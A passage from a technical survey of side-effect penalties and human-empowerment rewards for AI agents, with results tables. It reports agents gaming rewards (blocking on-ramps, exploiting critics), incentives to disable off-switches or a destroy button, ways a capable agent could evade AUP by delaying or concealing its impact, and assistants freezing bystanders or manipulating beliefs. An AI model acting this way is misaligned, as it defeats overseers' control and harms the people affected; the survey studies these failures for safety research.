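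The square root is the largest amount that the measured gain could owe to the part of the measured reward unrelated to the true reward. With r = 0.8, a measured gain of 2 and a divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 1. If the divergence is 25 instead, the bound is negative, so the policy could be worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to give this kind of guarantee.

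They tested both penalties in four simulated environments, each with a training reward that omits something important. In the traffic simulation, for instance, the reward was average speed, and an agent without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could move faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

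| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty did best in all four environments, most clearly in glucose and tomato watering. However, each result uses the penalty size that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose it this way. Leaving actions out of the occupancy made the chi-squared penalty do worse than the KL penalty in traffic.

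The occupancy penalty must also be estimated, because nobody can list the states a policy will visit. Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to distinguish the new policy's states from the reference policy's, and calculate the penalty from its output. This network is a critic, and the agent can exploit its mistakes. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the action and occupancy penalties coincide and the critic is unnecessary. They differ for agents that use tools over many steps.

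Neither penalty distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Both leave an agent unpenalized for copying a harmful habit of the reference policy, and both penalize an unusual solution by the same amount whether or not it has side effects.

### Preserving options and goals

Another group of penalties keeps track of which options an agent removes, which empowerment fails to do. They share the form

$$r-\beta\,d(s,s')$$

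where s is the current state, s' is a baseline state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and d measures the difference.

Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state:

$$d_{\text{RR}}(s,s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

R(s;x) can be defined as 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't, or as a value between 0 and 1 that falls with the time it takes. Gaining a new option does not compensate for losing an old one, so the agent is penalized for swapping one set of eight reachable states for another.

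The measure was designed to distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred. It does, but each additional vase soon adds very little to the penalty. In a room of vases that nobody can repair, breaking m of them leaves a fraction 2⁻ᵐ of the possible arrangements reachable, so the penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. The first vase adds 0.5 and the tenth about 0.001. Calculating the penalty exactly also requires the reachability of every state from every other, which is infeasible to compute beyond small grid worlds.

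Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ, which can be random, and penalize any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Qᵢ(s,a) is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between Qᵢ(s,a) and Qᵢ(s,∅), divided by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. It counts gains as well as losses because an agent that expects to be shut down could preserve its ability to pursue every goal by disabling its off-switch. The agent learns one Q-function per auxiliary goal instead of comparing all pairs of states.

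Turner and colleagues tested these penalties in five small grid worlds:

| Desired behaviour | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP with a model | AUP without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pushing a crate into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Not bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Not disabling the off-switch | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Not putting a rescued vase back in danger | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
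| Not stopping a pallet that a person is waiting for | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Turner and colleagues used 30 random goals, although 5 were enough. The model-based version had a perfect simulator that predicted nine steps ahead, while the model-free version compared only one action with one pause. With a discount factor of 0.996 and a goal that rewards being on, staying on forever was worth 250 points and pausing for one step before disabling the switch was worth 249. The penalty for disabling it immediately was therefore only 1 point. They expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as they do.

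AUP largely avoids the bystander and vase objections, because a notebook hardly affects which goals the agent can achieve, and smashing a vase affects every goal that involves it. The blackout is harder for AUP to handle. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the essay that introduced AUP, defines impact as a change in what can be attained, and uses the agent's own abilities as a substitute for humanity's. A battery-powered robot whose auxiliary goals are all about its own position might lose almost nothing in a blackout.

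*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test environment, based on the Game of Life, in which a small disturbance can spread into a chaotic pattern. It warned that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in such large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward function, because learning Q-functions for random rewards over everything the agent sees would have taken far too much data.

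Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead reward the agent for remaining able to do a randomly chosen task afterwards. That alone would give it a reason to take food away from a person, since some future task might need the food. So the reward counts only tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing:

$$V_i(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

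Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete task i from s, and γ is the discount factor. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, tasks that need it are impossible from s', so they add nothing. In worlds without randomness, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

In four tests that the exact calculation passed perfectly, an agent that instead used a small neural network's estimate averaged 0.05 interferences with a person's food per run, 0.12 broken vases, 0.22 boxes pushed into a corner, and 0.53 out of 2 possible side effects in a puzzle with several boxes. In a three-box version of the puzzle, the exact method ran out of memory. The agent using the network caused 1.04 side effects per run in that version, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. The network prevented most of the damage, but it was unreliable even in these tiny tests.

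### What counts as doing nothing

All three methods compare the agent's behaviour with inaction, but inaction isn't always safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that if the baseline is a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

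The choice of when the inaction begins also causes problems. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it. If the penalty compares the outcome with a world where the robot never acted, the intact vase counts as a deviation, so the robot has a reason to put the vase back after collecting the reward. Restarting the comparison at each step removes that incentive, but it fails in another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door. From then on, the comparison already includes a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the robot's penalty.

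Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the outcome with a world where the robot never acted, and continuing to reward the robot as long as the rescued vase stays safe. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, and they consider the problem unsolved.

They also point out that in a chaotic environment almost any action eventually changes almost everything. If walking across a room alters next month's weather, a strong penalty stops the agent from moving, while a weak one may not stop it from causing real damage. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists ways a capable agent could evade AUP, such as delaying its impact until after the period the penalty covers, or concealing what it has done so that people don't react.

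To ignore changes in the weather but count damage, an impact measure needs some knowledge of what people care about. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna said that an impact measure that includes no knowledge of human values probably can't be useful. One example discussed was a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which doesn't matter if the water is ordinary but might if it is some special kind. Krakovna still thought impact measures might have an advantage over learning human values in general, because a separate term for impact would make the agent's reward easier to interpret.

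## Rewarding an AI for preserving human control

Some researchers hope that rewarding an assistant for a person's empowerment will require less knowledge of human values than an influence penalty does. If the assistant keeps many outcomes within the person's reach, the person can choose among them without the assistant having to work out which one they want.

### Assistance without guessing the goal

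The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the person's goal from their behaviour and works towards it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) argues that this fails when there are many possible goals, when the true goal is not among the candidates, or when people don't act as the assistant's model expects. In the paper's example, a robot operates four doors and a person wants to go through door C. If the robot wrongly infers B, it opens only B. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

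Du and colleagues add the person's estimated empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant has:

$$\text{reward}=\text{other reward}+c\,\hat{\mathfrak{E}}_{\text{human}}$$

Their two experiments used different substitutes for channel capacity. In a gridworld, a simulated person was trapped by blocks that only the robot could move. The robot sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final states of the person and the blocks. If only the person acts in those trajectories and the sample includes every reachable state, this approaches the exact potential empowerment in a deterministic world. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

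| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment from counting states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
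| Variance of final states | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new information. Rewarding empowerment avoided this failure but took longer than goal inference did when it inferred the correct goal.

In the second experiment, people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. A learned copilot could change the player's commands but didn't know where the site was. Du and colleagues ran ten random trajectories from each state and used the variance of the lander's final position instead of counting distinct states, which makes no sense in a continuous world.

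Variance can rank situations in the wrong order. A person who can reach eight evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 has 3 bits of control and a variance of 0.43, while a person who can reach only the two endpoints has 1 bit and a variance of 1. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance while reducing control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that using variance as a substitute assumes weak noise of the same strength everywhere.

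The bonus still helped when 20 participants played 50 episodes with each of two copilots. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot that had the bonus and 17% with the one that didn't. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They reported somewhat more control over the lander with it, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of survey questions. Their comments suggested that it had made the lander more stable but given them less control over the side thrusters.

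When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The bonus is based on the variance in where the lander could go, regardless of who steers it, so a copilot that ignores the player loses none of the bonus. Estimating human control requires varying the human's actions separately from the assistant's.

### A learned estimate of the person's influence

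*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) rewards the robot for the person's effective empowerment, measured between their current action and the state at a random later time. This favours outcomes the person tends to pursue over outcomes they could reach but never try to reach.

As in the later EELMA, the estimate is the difference between the scores of two critics, only one of which sees the person's action. Here both critics also see the robot's action, and the difference is the robot's reward:

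$$r=\big(\phi(s,a_R,a_H)-\phi'(s,a_R)\big)\cdot\psi(s_+)$$

Here φ, φ′ and ψ are lists of numbers that neural networks produce, and each critic's score is the product of two such lists. EELMA's scores can be off by a different amount for every action. Myers and colleagues train each critic both to pick the right future for a situation and to pick the right situation for a future. With enough data, each critic's scores are then off by only a single constant, which doesn't change which action is best unless the robot can affect how long the episode lasts.

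They also prove a lower bound on the person's reward, like the one that Song and colleagues use to justify EELMA. If goals are again spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable and the horizon is long enough, then

$$J\ge\frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathfrak{E}}$$

J is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, 𝔈 is the discounted sum of effective empowerment in nats, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. When 𝔈 is 1 bit, J is at least 0.23 if β = 10 but only at least 0.02 if β = 100, so the same amount of empowerment guarantees a lower minimum reward for a more competent person.

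In harder versions of the block-moving task, with five to ten blocks, the new method clearly beat AvE, which did worse than a robot acting at random. Myers and colleagues then tested their method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate people. The table gives average task reward.

| Kitchen | Learned empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random robot |
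|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

These scores are good evidence that the estimate is a useful training reward in these kitchens, but weak evidence that it is accurate. A robot can succeed with a badly scaled estimate as long as the estimate ranks the robot's options correctly. It can also succeed for a reason other than the person's empowerment. For instance, a slow, stable lander is easier to land whether or not variance measures anyone's control. The comparison with AvE doesn't isolate accuracy either, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

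In the gridworld, a researcher could test the critics' estimate directly by simulating a person with a known policy, calculating the mutual information exactly, and comparing the two values in every state. Myers and colleagues instead report that their estimate became positive early in training and stayed positive, which would also be true of an estimate several times too high. Du and colleagues did compare their variance with known empowerment values, but only by eye and only for a pendulum.

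*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) extends the same aim to language models. Estimation is harder there because a person can write practically anything. A contrastive critic with batches of 256 could again estimate at most 8 bits, so an assistant rewarded with its estimate would earn no extra reward for preserving more control than that. Task success would again be an incomplete check, since an assistant can raise it by doing the work itself.

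### When helping one person costs another

All of these experiments involve one person and one assistant. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant is not trying to help. The user and the bystander walk to changing goals in a 5 × 5 grid, and the assistant moves boxes that can block either of them. The bystander counts as disempowered if their total empowerment over an episode is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

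Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and trained assistants with two objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
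| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander to keep them out of the user's way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-maximizing assistant froze the bystander less often because it already assumed in its calculation that the bystander would move at random.

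The 96% rate is clear evidence of harm, but the lower rates are hard to interpret. The paper defines disempowerment as any decrease in the bystander's empowerment, however small. If the experiments used that definition without a margin for error, an assistant with no systematic effect would appear to disempower the bystander in about half of the layouts. The layouts start with boxes around the user and keep the other boxes off the bystander's path, so the rates may not carry over to other settings.

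The measurement probably misses some harm. For each possible first action, the program lets everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon. It then calculates the mutual information between that first action and the person's final position. An assistant about to block the bystander's way therefore doesn't lower the bystander's score until the box is in place.

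As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment. They tested it on 110 new layouts. The ordinary empowerment-maximizing assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned more reward and the user earned less. Because the sum weights both people equally, if each had 1 bit of empowerment, the assistant would take the bystander's only bit to give the user 1.1 more. The assistant also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

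### Control that serves no goal

More empowerment can be worse for a person even when nobody else is around. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them fewer options for holidays. An assistant that only preserves options would have a reason to interfere with that decision. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this kind of objection precise by comparing empowerment with goals.

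Suppose a person has one of N goals, all equally likely, and an observer who doesn't know which one watches what happens. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal G and the path ξ that the world takes. It fits into a chain:

$$B\;\le\;I(G;\xi)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}$$

B is a floor that depends on how often people attain their goals. In the simplest case, where no path satisfies two goals and delays don't matter, let e be the average probability of failing to attain a goal. As long as e is no higher than the failure rate of random guessing, (N − 1)/N, the floor is

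$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

where h(e) is again the entropy of a coin with probability e. If people usually get what they are after, an observer can usually tell the goal from the outcome, so the outcome must carry information about the goal. With four goals and a 10% failure rate, that is at least 1.37 bits. The goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so revelation cannot exceed the directed information from actions to path. That, in turn, can't exceed its own maximum, potential empowerment.

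Each quantity can be large while the one to its left is zero. A person may have many options and use none, which gives high empowerment but no directed information. If they press working buttons at random, their actions influence the world, but no goal can be inferred from them. If the buttons are swapped, the goal can be inferred perfectly from the outcome, but the person never attains it.

The most worrying case for an empowerment-maximizing assistant is an interface full of irrelevant options. For example, a person might have three steps to act and four goals, each to enter a particular room. One robot policy lets the person enter the rooms, while the other blocks them but provides a board of seven switches that do nothing useful.

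| Robot's policy | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms open, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Rooms blocked, switches working | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |

With the switches, the person can flip one of seven or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 paths, or 9 bits. With the rooms, they can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps or never enter, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment picks the switches, and a perfect estimator would only make that choice more certain. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

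The simulation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues covered 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and eight actions and five possible outcomes per state. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this as close to a coin flip, but two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. The disagreements were mostly mild, since the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. However, agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, even though the simulation excluded irrelevant options and swapped buttons.

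### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure attainment directly. For each goal g in a set of candidates, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried, and call that probability C_g. The person's power in bits is

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Someone who can attain any of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits. The exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2, gives extra weight to reliability, so two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. Like POWER, this measure averages over many goals, but it uses a model of how people behave instead of assuming they follow the best possible policy.

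In the example with the rooms and switches, the person has 2 bits of power when the rooms are open and can attain none of the four goals when they are blocked, so a robot that maximizes this measure opens the rooms. The measure can also fall when a person gets too many options. Suppose each option leads to a different goal, and the person is e^β times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. For β = 3, power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 1,000 options, it falls to −1.4 bits because the person hardly ever finds the right one, whereas empowerment rises to 9.97 bits.

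In 2026, Heitzig and Potham derived the formula from a list of axioms, apart from the choice of ζ and of a simple discount for delay. They also combined the power of several people in a way that protects those who have least:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined score of 0. If the robot takes one person's only bit, the score stays below 0 however much power the other person gains. With the equal sum that Yang and colleagues tested, the same trade would raise the score if the other person gained enough power.

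The evidence that a robot can learn from this objective is still slight. In the 2025 experiment, a locked door separated one simulated person from part of a gridworld. The robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way in all five training runs, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. The gridworld was small enough for the robot to store a separate value for every state, and Heitzig and Potham leave estimation in larger worlds to later work.

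This approach replaces the problem of estimating mutual information with two others. The first is choosing the set of goals, because the measure ignores irrelevant options only to the extent that someone has left them out of that set. If the set includes every possible wallpaper, the menu of 1,024 wallpapers scores 10 bits again. Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure is at least as large as empowerment in a simple one-step world where every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person is fully rational.

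The other is modelling how people would behave for each goal, including goals they have never pursued. The best menu size in the earlier example is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), so raising β from 3 to 4 increases it from 19 options to 54. If a robot's model overstates people's abilities, the robot will count some goals as attainable when they aren't. The model in the 2025 version is partly unrealistic by design. It assumes that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out, because this gives the robot a reason to make binding commitments.

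Even with a perfect model, a robot that maximizes human power might not let people switch it off. Heitzig and Potham calculate that in most cases the robot would leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, since a destroyed robot could no longer help anyone. They also expect that it might manipulate people's beliefs about one another if that makes people's goals easier to attain.

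### A floor from interaction logs

A developer who only wants to monitor a deployed assistant doesn't need to know what people could attain if they tried. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a lower bound on goal revelation that needs only two averages from a log. One is P̄, the share of interactions in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing. The other is K̄, the average number of candidate goals that an outcome satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. With N equally likely goals, a randomly chosen goal would be satisfied with probability q = K̄/N, and

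$$I(G;\xi)\ge \bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{q}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}$$

Suppose there are 16 goals and each outcome satisfies two of them on average, so q is 1/8. If people succeed 80% of the time, the floor is 1.72 bits. If an update to the assistant lowers the success rate to 50%, the floor drops to 0.60 bits. Unlike the floor B, this one allows goals to overlap. It is also easy to estimate, since 10,000 independent interactions are enough to measure it to within about 0.04 bits at 95% confidence if q is known.

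The floor has to be read together with the success rate, because it is zero when people succeed exactly as often as chance predicts and rises when they succeed either more or less often. In this example, an assistant that always prevents people from reaching their goal scores 0.19 bits, because an observer can infer from the outcome what the person didn't want.

The log must also record which goal each person was pursuing, and people may stop pursuing goals that the assistant has made impossible. Suppose eight of the 16 goals become impossible and users give up on them, while succeeding 80% of the time with the other eight. If outcomes satisfy two goals on average, the calculation still gives 1.72 bits. But the success rate over all 16 goals is 40%, so the floor should be 0.34 bits. The theorem assumes that every goal is equally likely, and this assumption fails just when people are gradually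 losing control. A developer could guard against this by regularly asking some users to attempt goals drawn at random from the full list.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor only for monitoring. An assistant trained to raise it could do so by steering people towards goals that are easy to satisfy.
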